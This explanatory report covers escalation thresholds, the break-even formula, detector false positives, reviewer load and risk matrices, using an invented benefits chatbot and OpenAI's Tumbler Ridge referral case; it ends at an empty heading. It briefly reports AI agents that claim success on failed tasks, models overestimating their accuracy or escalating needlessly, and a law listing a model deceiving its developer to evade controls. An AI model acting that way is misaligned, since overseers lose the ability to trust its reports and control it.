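# Escalation thresholds, drift tolerances and documentation standards in organisational AI risk management

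## Risk tolerance, thresholds and escalation: the terms and the roles

AI risk management deals with the harm an organisation's AI systems might do to the organisation itself or to other people. Most of it is ordinary administration. People test a system before release, monitor it afterwards, and decide whether to keep using it when something looks wrong. Escalation thresholds set out which signs of trouble must go to someone with more authority. Drift tolerances set out how far a system's behaviour may move from its starting point before someone must act. Documentation standards set out what staff must write down and how long they must keep it.

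Much of the vocabulary comes from finance and cybersecurity, and people use it loosely. The UK Government Finance Function's *Risk Appetite Guidance Note* (2021) points out that organisations often treat "risk appetite" and "risk tolerance" as the same thing. It instead distinguished an optimal position, the level of risk an organisation aims for, from a tolerable position, the level it is willing to accept. The Treasury has since deleted the note from the web page for its *Orange Book*, the government's handbook on risk, because it was out of date.

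The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes risk appetite from risk tolerance, which is clearer than using the terms interchangeably. Risk appetite is a general statement, set by an organisation's most senior leaders, of the kind and amount of risk it will take to reach its goals. Risk tolerance is the measurable limit of acceptable risk for one system or one kind of harm. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) uses office email as an example. The appetite is for email to work for the large majority of the day, and the tolerance is that no interruption during core hours may last more than five minutes. A manager can tell whether an interruption exceeded the tolerance, but it is hard to say what would count as failing to meet the appetite.

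### One number, from the board to the screen

An invented example shows how the terms fit together. No such agency or chatbot exists, and the figures serve only for the arithmetic.

A government agency runs a chatbot that advises the public on who qualifies for welfare benefits, how to claim them and by what date. The chatbot does not decide claims, and it handles 100,000 conversations a week. An answer counts as wrong if following it would lead a person to lose money they are entitled to or to claim money they are not entitled to. The metric to track is the share of conversations that contain a wrong answer.

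The board first describes its risk appetite in words. It accepts some incomplete answers in exchange for a service that is open day and night, but it has a low appetite for advice that leaves claimants worse off. Nobody could tell from this whether last week was acceptable, so the chief executive, with advice from the head of risk, turns it into a tolerance that no more than 0.5% of conversations may contain a wrong answer. At this volume, that is 500 conversations a week, or 26,000 a year. These counts are worth stating with the percentage, because 0.5% may sound strict on its own.

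Having experts read every conversation would cost too much, so benefits advisers check a random sample of 2,000 each week. The tolerance for a sample of that size is ten wrong answers. The baseline, or recorded starting state, is the error rate the advisers found before launch, which was 0.2%, or four in 2,000.

A threshold is a value at which something must happen. The agency sets two of them below the tolerance, to give people time to act before the service reaches its limit. At six wrong answers in the week's sample, the engineer on duty sees an alert on their screen. An alert is a signal that a measurement has crossed a set value, and someone only has to look at it. It will often be a false alarm, because even if the true rate is still 0.2%, chance alone puts six or more wrong answers in the sample about one week in five. At eight wrong answers, the team must escalate the case, which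 means passing it to a person or body with more authority for a decision. The condition that requires someone to do this is called the escalation threshold.

The 500 conversations in the tolerance have become ten in a sample, eight in a rule and six on a screen. Each step makes the number easier to act on but a less direct measure of what the board cared about, which was claimants losing money. If the advisers tend to miss a certain kind of error, the screen shows no warning and the harm continues, even though nobody has broken a rule.

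### Who does what

The usual template for dividing the work is the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). In the IIA (2020) version, the first line provides the product or service and manages its risks as part of the job. The second line, which includes functions such as risk management, compliance and information security, provides expertise and monitors and challenges the first line. The third line, internal audit, independently assesses whether the whole arrangement works. The board sets the risk appetite, delegates the running of the organisation to management and oversees the result. All three lines work at the same time, despite the numbering.

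The IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026) include a new version of the Three Lines Model, which replaced the old paper in July. The new version keeps the core structure, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), an accounting firm's summary.

In the benefits agency, the service manager and the engineers are the first line and the head of risk leads the second. The advisers who check the weekly sample are harder to place, because if they reported to the service manager, the manager would control a count that reflects the manager's own performance. NIST, in the online playbook for its AI risk framework, recommends separate management for the people who develop a system and the people who test it, and says this may help against groupthink and the reluctance to abandon work already paid for. The agency's advisers therefore report to the head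 of risk.

The IIA says, however, that the second line is never fully independent of management, whatever its reporting lines, because its advice and challenge are part of how management decides. Internal audit protects its independence by staying out of management decisions, and its head can meet the board without managers present. Internal audit is therefore the wrong recipient for an alarm, because an auditor who decides whether the chatbot stays on cannot later give the board a detached opinion of that decision. The auditor's task is to check some months later whether the weeks with eight wrong answers were reported to the head of risk.

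Guidance differs on who should set the tolerance. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) gives senior leaders the job of setting both appetite and tolerance, and recommends that the departmental board sign off the appetite. US federal guidance, which NIST quotes, places tolerance lower down, generally at programme or component level. Setting it there involves a trade-off, because the people close to a system know best what it can achieve but are also the most tempted to choose a limit that it already meets.

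How well the three lines model suits AI developers is a fairly recent question. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) proposes ways for AI companies to adopt it, mainly to close gaps in risk coverage and help the board oversee management more effectively. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) focuses on the third line, internal audit, which it argues gives the board a more complete picture by providing information separately from management. It also concedes that organisations often implement the model poorly. NIST accepts that three lines may be impractical for smaller organisations and points instead to "effective challenge", a practice in which experts with enough standing to change a design decision question it openly.

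Even where all three lines exist, the board may receive their findings separately. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals by the information company Wolters Kluwer. The survey found that 60% of organisations had not begun to combine the work of these functions or were in the early stages, and 9% had a mature arrangement.

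### What an escalation rule has to contain

An escalation rule needs five parts: a condition, a named recipient, a deadline, a required action and a record. For example, when the advisers find eight or more wrong answers in a week's sample, the benefits agency's rule might require the service manager to inform the head of risk within one working day. The head of risk would then decide within one further day whether to switch off the affected topic, route it to human advisers or leave it running, and would enter the count, the decision, the reasons and any objections in the risk log.

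An escalation rule that lacks one of its parts still looks like a rule, so the gap is easy to miss. Without a condition, escalation depends on how worried and how brave a junior member of staff is. Without a named recipient, the message goes to a shared inbox where each reader assumes that another will deal with it. NIST suggests that organisations document who will receive a concern about an AI system and whether that person has the authority to modify, limit or stop it. The authority probably matters more, because a recipient who lacks it can only escalate the concern again.

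Escalation needs a deadline because of the volume of conversations. At the escalation threshold, 0.4% of conversations contain a wrong answer, so each day of delay adds about 57 more. The UK toolkit prompts teams to consider whether they can react to a problem in "an appropriate timeframe", which is a sensible prompt but can't work as a rule until someone specifies a number of hours. One of the sample tolerances in NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025; ERM is enterprise risk management) is firmer. It requires a government agency to patch its mission-critical systems against the most severe software vulnerabilities within 14 days of discovery. NIST offers this as a tolerance statement, and it has a condition, an action and a deadline. It would fall short as an escalation rule because it requires no record and doesn't name anyone to be told if the agency misses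 the deadline.

The action the rule requires must be a decision between stated options. A head of risk who only has to "consider" the finding can comply by reading an email. One option should be to stop the AI system, which requires preparation. The toolkit recommends procedures for bypassing or deactivating an AI system, backup systems to keep the service going, and regular review of the thresholds that trigger those procedures.

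Busy people skip recording their decisions, especially decisions to do nothing. The Government Finance Function advised organisations to record the justification and evidence whenever they take a decision outside their risk appetite. An auditor needs that record to check that the rule was applied, and the next head of risk needs it to see whether a supposedly one-off decision to leave a system running has been repeated.

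### Technical risks and ethics risks

The example so far has concerned a technical risk, the risk that a system fails to do what its makers intended, such as by going offline, slowing down or getting a fact wrong. An ethics risk is the risk that a system treats people unfairly, deceives them or violates their rights, even when it works as designed. The two overlap, but an organisation that watches only for malfunctions will miss many ethics risks.

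Suppose that 5,000 of the chatbot's weekly conversations are with people writing in a second language, who get a wrong answer 2.1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for everyone else. That makes 105 wrong answers in the small group and 95 in the large one. The total of 200 exactly matches the baseline rate of 0.2%, even though the small group's error rate is 21 times that of the large group. The weekly sample hardly helps, because it would contain about 100 conversations from the small group, with about two wrong answers among them, which is too few to support a conclusion in any single week.

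An organisation can measure a gap in error rates between groups if it knows which users belong to which group, but many ethics risks are harder to measure. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* scores each risk by multiplying likelihood by impact, both on a scale from 1 to 5. It classes downtime and financial loss as quantifiable impacts, and "equity and fairness", public trust and loss of privacy as non-quantifiable ones. In its scoring table, impact rises from level 3 to level 4 when downtime goes from 4–8 hours to 8–24 hours, or when a negative impact on fairness goes from "noticeable" to "significant". Two honest assessors could therefore score the same chatbot differently, and multiplying likelihood by impact would make their differing judgements look like measurements.

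There are reasons for this beyond lazy drafting. Fairness has no natural unit like the hour or the pound, and people disagree about whether it requires, say, equal error rates for every group or the same treatment for everyone regardless of group. Legal standards can also conflict. NIST warns that some techniques for reducing bias rely on demographic data and could be in tension with laws against treating people differently by group. Respecting most people's rights does not make up for violating one person's, so a chatbot that deceives one claimant cannot offset that by being honest with a thousand others. People who are harmed may never find out, which makes complaints a weak signal. The toolkit does list one countable item for ethics, the number of reported ethical breaches or controversies, but that number could be low because users have given up complaining.

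An escalation rule can still cover ethics risks, but its condition changes. Where a rate is unavailable, an event can trigger escalation, such as one credible report that the chatbot discouraged an eligible person from claiming. A person then has to judge what counts as credible. The other four parts of the rule stay the same.

### Process measures and outcome measures

An organisation can check its arrangements with process measures or outcome measures. Process measures count activity, such as reviews held, forms filed and the share of escalations answered on time. Outcome measures count harm, or harm avoided. For the benefits agency, the outcome that matters is how many people lost money through bad advice, and how much they lost. The weekly count of wrong answers falls between the two. It comes much closer to measuring harm than a count of meetings does, but it is still imprecise, because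 a wrong answer does no harm if the person ignores it, and a single one can cost a family a year's payments.

Process measures are cheap, quick to collect and under the organisation's control, which is why reports to boards are full of them. They are useful because an escalation procedure that nobody follows cannot protect anyone. But following a procedure does not show that it protects people. The agency could score 100% for a year by answering every escalation within a day and deciding each time to leave the chatbot running, and claimants would be no better off.

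Outcome measures can mislead when they are taken too soon after a change. After a scandal or a new policy, managers pay attention, staff check more carefully and the figures often improve. Some of the improvement would have come anyway, because organisations tend to act after an unusually bad spell, and such spells tend to end. Sustained risk reduction therefore means lower harm that persists after the first months of attention. If the agency cut wrong answers from 500 a week to 200 in the first quarter but was back at 450 a year later, the reduction was temporary. To tell whether a reduction has lasted, the agency must still be measuring in the second year, with the same definition of a wrong answer and the same sampling method.

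## How the level of an escalation threshold is chosen

The benefits agency's escalation threshold of eight wrong answers warns it before it reaches its tolerance of ten, but the threshold doesn't reflect the drawbacks of escalating or how much harm it prevents. When deciding whether to escalate a single case, such as one worrying conversation, the agency can weigh those drawbacks directly against the harm prevented. The method comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer described it in 1975 for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain.

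### The break-even rule

Let p be the probability that a case is real. Let B be what the organisation gains by escalating a real case instead of leaving it alone, and let C be what it loses by escalating a false one. B and C need the same unit, which could be pounds, staff hours or a rougher measure of harm. Escalating brings an expected gain of pB and an expected loss of (1 − p)C, so it is worth doing when

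pB > (1 − p)C.

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore

p > C / (B + C).

The right-hand side is the break-even point, or bar. It depends only on the ratio of B to C, so an organisation that can't put a figure on either may still be able to set the bar by judging, for example, that missing a real case is about ten times as bad as investigating a false one.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the medical version as 1/(1 + B/H), which is the same formula with H in place of C. H is the net harm of treating someone who does not have the disease. B is the difference in outcome between treating and not treating a sick patient, so it excludes recoveries that would have happened anyway. Djulbegovic and colleagues also note that doctors have not used the model widely, partly because its thresholds often look implausibly far from the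 ones doctors apply.

The rule also applies to an AI agent deciding whether to act on its own answer or hand the decision to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that if a mistake costs four times as much as the person's time, the agent should hand over whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 25%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) also accounts for errors by the recipient. In its model, a junior agent with no work left to do should escalate only if its chance of error exceeds the senior's chance of error plus the cost of escalating, expressed as a share of the cost of a mistake. If the senior is wrong 5% of the time and escalating costs 1% as much as a mistake, the threshold is 6%. If the recipient has no authority to act, B is close to zero and the threshold rises towards 100%.

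### Rare cases and false flags

Suppose that 20 of the chatbot's 100,000 weekly conversations are dangerous, meaning that the user shows signs of planning suicide. A detector (software that reads each conversation and flags the worrying ones) catches 90% of the dangerous conversations but also flags 1% of the rest. Each week it therefore produces 18 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 1.8% of its flags are correct.

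Whether 1.8% is enough depends on what happens after a flag. If a trained colleague only reads the conversation, a false flag wastes a few minutes, and B might be 99 times C. The minimum is then 1%, so review is worthwhile. In units of C, the agency gains 18 × 99 = 1,782 and loses 1,000.

Calling an outside authority such as the emergency services is different because a false call may send strangers to someone's door, reveal private details and frighten that person away from claiming benefits. If B is only 4 times C, the threshold is 20%. Calling about every flag would gain 72 units and lose 1,000.

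A better detector would help, but it would have to be much better. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a tool flags a real case than a false one. For the agency's detector this is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. Multiplying it by the odds before the flag gives the odds after it:

1 to 4,999 before the flag × 90 = about 1 to 56 after it.

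A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 1,250. To reach that ratio, a detector that caught 90% of dangerous conversations could make only about 72 false flags a week. Pollanen applies the formula to tools that US courts use to predict violent offences by defendants awaiting trial. If 3% of defendants are later arrested for such an offence, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 for half of its flags to be correct. Current tools have ratios of roughly 2 to 6, according to published evidence. Rescaling a tool's scores does not help, because the same people remain above and below the threshold.

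The chatbot example uses invented figures, but its low rate of cases is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. About 12% of flags from the agency's detector would be correct at the higher rate, and about 4% at the lower one. OpenAI acknowledged that it must tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of real cases.

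Summary measures of accuracy can hide how often a detector flags people wrongly. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a test of how well language models spot employees who misuse their access, compared two models with the same F1 score, a common measure that combines missed cases and false flags. One escalated three people and the other escalated 41. Buyers therefore need to see a detector's false-positive rate separately.

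Some false flags are more wasteful than others. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. But when experts checked such detections, they usually found borderline material and rarely anything harmless. Similarly, a reviewer at the agency might find that a wrongly flagged user is in distress but not in danger, and help anyway, which would lower C.

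### A separate threshold for each tier

Review changes the probability used for the next decision. If the agency's reviewers pass on 16 of the 18 real cases and 20 of the 1,000 false ones, 44% of the 36 conversations they pass on are real cases, well above the 20% threshold for an outside call. A single threshold would not suit both steps. At 1%, the agency would call the emergency services about a thousand times a week, and at 20% it would review none of the detector's flags unless it could pick out a much more reliable subset. Each tier needs its own threshold, based on the costs of that step and the proportion of real cases among those that reach it.

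*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate someone to be notified if they seem at serious risk of harming themselves. When automated monitoring flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send the notification, and aims to decide in under an hour. The design also limits the harm from a mistaken notification, because the user chose the contact beforehand and the message includes no chat details. OpenAI also refers users to the police in some cases. A mistaken referral would do much more harm, so referrals need a higher threshold.

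### Reviewers' capacity and attention

The case for review assumes that somebody reads all 1,018 flags. If the agency has two reviewers who can each clear 300 a week, the backlog grows by 418 a week. After four weeks it amounts to nearly three weeks' work, and a message about suicide could wait that long to be read. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) states the general condition that flags must arrive more slowly than reviewers can clear them. It proposes adjusting the detector until the number of flags is within what reviewers can handle.

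Suppose a stricter cut-off produces 593 flags, 13 of them real. The reviewers can now keep up, but the agency misses five more dangerous conversations a week. Those five were among the 425 flags it dropped, so about 1.2% of the dropped flags were real, which is still above the 1% bar. If C already includes the cost of a reviewer's time, the agency should hire another reviewer instead of tightening the cut-off. If only three of the dropped flags had been real, the share would have been below the bar, and the stricter cut-off would have been right even if the agency had enough reviewers. The bar therefore applies to the extra flags a looser cut-off adds, and the average over all flags can mislead.

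*Queue & AI* (2026) also accounts for the delay each review causes to everything waiting behind it, so congestion raises the level of risk at which review is worthwhile. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) shows that a threshold can leave staff with unused time if it is too high, or fill their time with cases that benefit little from their attention if it is too low.

When review capacity fixes the number of flags, the share of failures caught depends heavily on how well the detector ranks cases. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied AI agents that report success on tasks they have failed. If people reviewed the 10% of runs that each detector rated most suspicious, a simple text classifier would find 72% of these failures, compared with 13% for the strongest AI judge in the comparison, an older Claude model. Even with the classifier, half of the flagged runs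 were false alarms.

People also miss more real cases when nearly everything they see is harmless. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, during which about 1% of all scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The two settings differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. If the agency's reviewers also missed 30%, they would recognise about 13 of the 18 real cases instead of 16, and the threshold for review would rise from 1% to about 1.3%.

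Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings as they multiply. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of warnings about drug interactions, depending on the health system. One medical centre's software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew and redesigned the system, which cut alerts by 75%.

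These figures do not prove that clinicians had stopped paying attention. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may be a justified response to a duplicate warning or a known exception, and advises managers to track the reasons for overrides and the patient outcomes that follow. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a UK study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance than those who received fewer than ten. The study relied partly on nurses' own reports at a single point in time, so it can't show that the alerts caused the lower vigilance.

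One remedy is to add known cases to the queue. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a rare letter T among Ls. The students found more real targets when the researchers scattered extra ones through the task and gave feedback on them. This mostly helped with targets that resembled the extra ones. The agency could therefore add invented dangerous conversations to its queue, but they would have to be varied and realistic, and they would take some of the reviewers' time.

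### The forms a threshold can take

The break-even rule gives a probability, but staff rarely see a probability on a screen, so an organisation has to turn it into a condition that they can check.

| Form | Example for the benefits chatbot | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| A number | Eight or more wrong answers in the weekly sample | A harm that someone can count |
| A list of events | Any credible report that the chatbot discouraged an eligible person from claiming | Someone having thought of the event beforehand |
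| Several conditions at once | Two detectors both flag the conversation | Detectors that make different mistakes |
| A severity and likelihood matrix | Any risk in a red cell | Ratings that fit the grid |
| A score | Any conversation that scores 80 or more out of 100 | Scores that match real frequencies |

Numerical thresholds are the easiest to audit, but AI developers often don't set them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI risk tolerances are often implicit in company policies and practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 0% both for stating its risk tolerance fully in numbers and for stating it partly in numbers.

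Laws often use lists of events as thresholds because a list avoids the need to estimate a probability. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares several. The EU AI Act's list of serious incidents includes deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. California's SB 53 includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, provided this materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has yet been harmed. A list also allows a complaint from a member of the public to trigger escalation, which matters because monitoring software misses many incidents. The paper cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

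Requiring several conditions at once greatly reduces false alarms if the conditions are independent. Suppose the agency adds a second detector as good as the first and escalates only when both flag a conversation. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 16 true flags and 10 false ones remain, so 62% of flags are real. But two detectors built from similar data will often make the same mistakes. If the second wrongly flags 30% of the conversations the first wrongly flagged, 300 false flags remain and only about 5% of flags are real. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that raising the number of matches required cuts false flags quickly, but past a certain point also loses many real cases.

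A score combines several signals into one figure, so an agency can move the cut-off when staffing changes. A score of 80 can be read as an 80% probability only if someone has checked it against outcomes. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content because its classifier underestimated the severity, and that it was adjusting the thresholds.

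An AI agent's estimate of its own accuracy needs the same check. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation. Some models acted on their own answer as soon as they were slightly more likely than not to be right, while others escalated most decisions even at 90% accuracy. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and task condition. GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and escalating 64.7% of the time, and 87.1% of the time when the researchers told it the relative costs and let it reason for longer. Newer models may do better, but an organisation can only find out by testing the model it plans to use.

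### How a risk matrix can misrank risks

A risk matrix gives each risk a level for likelihood and a level for severity, and the cell where they meet sets the response. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) illustrates this for general-purpose AI with scales from 1 to 5. Likelihood runs from 1 (a chance below 1%) to 5 (above 90%), and severity from 1 (a mild inconvenience) to 5 (a death or more than $10 million of damage). Multiplying the levels, as the UK government's toolkit also does, gives the same score of 5 to a very small chance of a death and a near-certain mild inconvenience. The levels only rank harms, so level 5 is not necessarily five times as bad as level 1.

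Errors can occur even without multiplying scores. Suppose the agency uses a matrix with two levels on each axis. A likelihood above 50% a year counts as high, and so does a loss to claimants above £1 million. A risk that is high on one axis and low on the other gets a medium rating, and one that is low on both gets a low rating.

| Risk | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
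| Outdated eligibility rules | 45% | £900,000 | £405,000 | Low |
| Corrupted payment dates | 5% | £1,400,000 | £70,000 | Medium |

The matrix puts the payment dates first, although the outdated rules have an expected loss nearly six times as large.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. A matrix can do worse than ranking at random when the more severe risks are also the less likely ones. Severe risks are often less likely because organisations work hard to make severe harms rare.

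Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why no risk matrix can match the true ranking of risks everywhere. If likelihood is on one axis and severity on the other, all risks with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve. The cells have horizontal and vertical edges, so the curves cut across them. Careful colouring can limit the resulting errors. For every red risk to be larger than every green one, no red cell may share an edge with a green cell, so the matrix needs at least three colours.

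Risk matrices may mislead less in practice than the theory suggests. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, built a matrix for 12 infections that blood transfusions could spread in Canada. The more severe infections were generally rarer, which is the pattern Cox warned about. The matrix still separated low risks from medium ones correctly, and misrankings appeared only when the researchers added artificial data points. However, the low category grouped risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers recommend using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them.

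How people read a risk matrix also matters. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,699 people in which matrices did not always convey risks better than plain text. Readers understood the matrices better when the axis labels rose in proportion to the risk (1, 5, 25, 125, 625) than when they ran from 1 to 5.

A board might still prefer the matrix's ranking because it cares more about a rare disaster than the expected loss implies. That preference is legitimate, but the board should state it openly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes thresholds made of several pairs of likelihood and severity, which an organisation can plot on a graph. The agency could use such a threshold to set a lower acceptable likelihood for more serious harms. A matrix is better for starting a discussion about which risks to examine than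 for deciding when someone must escalate.

### Objections and replies

An organisation can estimate the probabilities needed for the break-even rule by counting, if the events are frequent. If the agency's reviewers read 500 randomly chosen flags and find nine real cases, the true share is probably between 0.8% and 3.4%. This is well below the 20% threshold for calling an outside authority about every flag, but it leaves some doubt about whether the share exceeds the 1% threshold for review. Critics can fairly object that nobody knows the probabilities, particularly for missed cases, which are much harder to count because only about two of the 99,000 or so unflagged conversations each week are dangerous.

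B and C are also uncertain, and they depend partly on values. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that doctors have no agreed method for setting a treatment threshold. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* starts from clinicians' intuitive weighing of harms and benefits. They may treat malaria when it is not very probable, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. An organisation can also work backwards from such judgements. A 20% threshold means accepting up to four false calls for each real one, and managers can say whether that seems right without putting a figure on B. The objection to a numerical threshold is much stronger for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no past cases to count, and a list of warning events is then easier to defend than an invented probability.

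A different objection is that there are some ethical harms organisations should never weigh against costs. The law sometimes takes this view. The EU AI Act counts a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights as a serious incident, whatever it would cost to prevent. An organisation can do the same by listing events that always go to the head of risk, such as a confirmed case of the chatbot deceiving a claimant.

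The agency must still decide how much evidence is enough, since a false escalation can also violate rights. Pollanen compares the flags on defendants, by analogy, with legal standards of proof, the lowest of which is "more likely than not", or above 50%. He does not claim that the law on detention requires this standard. If the agency adopted it for calls to an outside authority, the 44% that its reviewers achieve would fall short, even though it exceeds the break-even level. The agency would need more evidence before calling, perhaps from a second reviewer or a conversation with the user. A 50% minimum is easier to defend for detaining someone than for checking on someone who may be about to die. Setting a low threshold for internal review and a higher one for action against a person can respect rights on both sides.

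Staff may also learn to keep readings just under the threshold, even without being outright dishonest. An adviser who has already found seven wrong answers may mark the next doubtful one as correct, especially if an escalation brings the team extra work or blame. In the break-even rule, C is then higher for the individual than for the organisation. Managers can narrow this gap by not punishing people for false alarms, and by having someone who doesn't know the week's total regrade a sample of the answers.

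The organisation can also look for suspicious patterns in the weekly counts. If the true error rate were steady at 0.4%, chance would produce about seven weeks a year with seven wrong answers and about seven with eight, so a year with fourteen sevens and no eights would need explaining. Another check is to seed cases for which the organisation already knows the right answer. Airport security systems do this by projecting images of fake weapons into scans of real luggage, and Becker and colleagues note that US screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain. Seeding mainly detects inattention, but it would also reveal an adviser who habitually marked wrong answers as correct. None of these checks helps if the chatbot really does produce seven wrong answers every week. Detecting that would require an alarm that adds up small excesses over time.

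## Thresholds that depend on judgment: when OpenAI reports a user to the police

OpenAI's threshold for reporting a ChatGPT user to the police depends on judgment, whereas many escalation thresholds use a count, a score or a listed event. Staff read the user's conversations and decide whether they show a credible and imminent danger to other people. In June 2025 OpenAI decided that one user's conversations did not show such a danger, and eight months later that user killed eight people.

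### The June 2025 decision

In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, OpenAI's vice president of global policy described how the company handled the account (O’Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers examined it to determine whether it broke OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

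On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI discovered her second account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. The province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as Turki reported in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (2026).

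The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days. According to this summary, about a dozen employees discussed the account and some urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, but management decided against it. Fortune (2026), summarising the same report, wrote that the group of employees itself decided not to, so it is unclear whether managers overruled their staff.

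*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Thirty complaints filed in September also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. One of these complaints alleges "on information and belief" that Altman ratified the decision, meaning that the plaintiff believes this but does not know it at first hand.

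Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. Kwon also denied that public relations played any role and said the investigators report to him. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether the investigators recommended a referral.

British Columbia's lawsuit also alleges that company leaders refused a recommendation to tell the police. The suit draws on the *Wall Street Journal* report and whistleblowers, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), so it is only partly independent of the press accounts. No court has tested these allegations.

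### What "credible and imminent" leaves out

A spokesperson told the *Wall Street Journal* that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The risk had to be both credible and imminent, which may reconcile the conflicting accounts. The investigators could have found the threat credible, as the plaintiffs say, while whoever made the decision found it was not imminent, in which case they disagreed more about the rule than about the evidence.

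Under a literal reading of the imminence requirement, the decision may even have been correct, since the attack was eight months away. Requiring imminence makes sense for someone who will keep seeing the person, such as a doctor who can call the police next week if a patient gets worse. But OpenAI was banning the account, so as far as it knew, it would see nothing more from the user. The day of a ban is therefore the last good opportunity to tell anyone.

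Credibility is hard to judge too. O'Leary says that OpenAI has made its criteria more flexible because a user may pose a risk without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of planned violence. An invented example shows how much a rule requiring all three could miss. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 flagged accounts, ten of which belong to people who will attack someone. Each of those ten has a 60% chance of mentioning a target, a 50% chance of mentioning a means and a 30% chance of mentioning a time. The other 9,990 users are writing fiction or venting anger, and each detail has a 10% chance of appearing in their conversations. In both groups, the details occur independently.

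| Details required | Attackers referred, on average | Harmless users referred | Share of referrals that are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 of 10 | about 10 | 8% |
| Any two | 4.5 of 10 | about 280 | 1.6% |

The strict rule misses nine in ten attackers. The looser rule catches five times as many attackers but makes 28 times as many false referrals. Its extra referrals include 3.6 attackers and about 270 harmless people, so under the break-even rule they are worth making only if failing to refer an attacker is at least 75 times as bad as referring a harmless person. If the police could stop only one in four of the attacks they heard about, an attack would have to be at least 300 times as bad as a false referral. Many people would accept that ratio for a school shooting, but perhaps not for a threatened punch.

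The strict rule would work better in real conversations, because someone who mentions a date has often mentioned a target as well. OpenAI lets staff and outside experts refer a case even when the user has stated none of the details, so it does not follow a two-out-of-three rule either. This can catch an attacker who says little, but it gives an auditor less to check, and two careful reviewers may disagree about the same conversation.

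### How strict the old rule was

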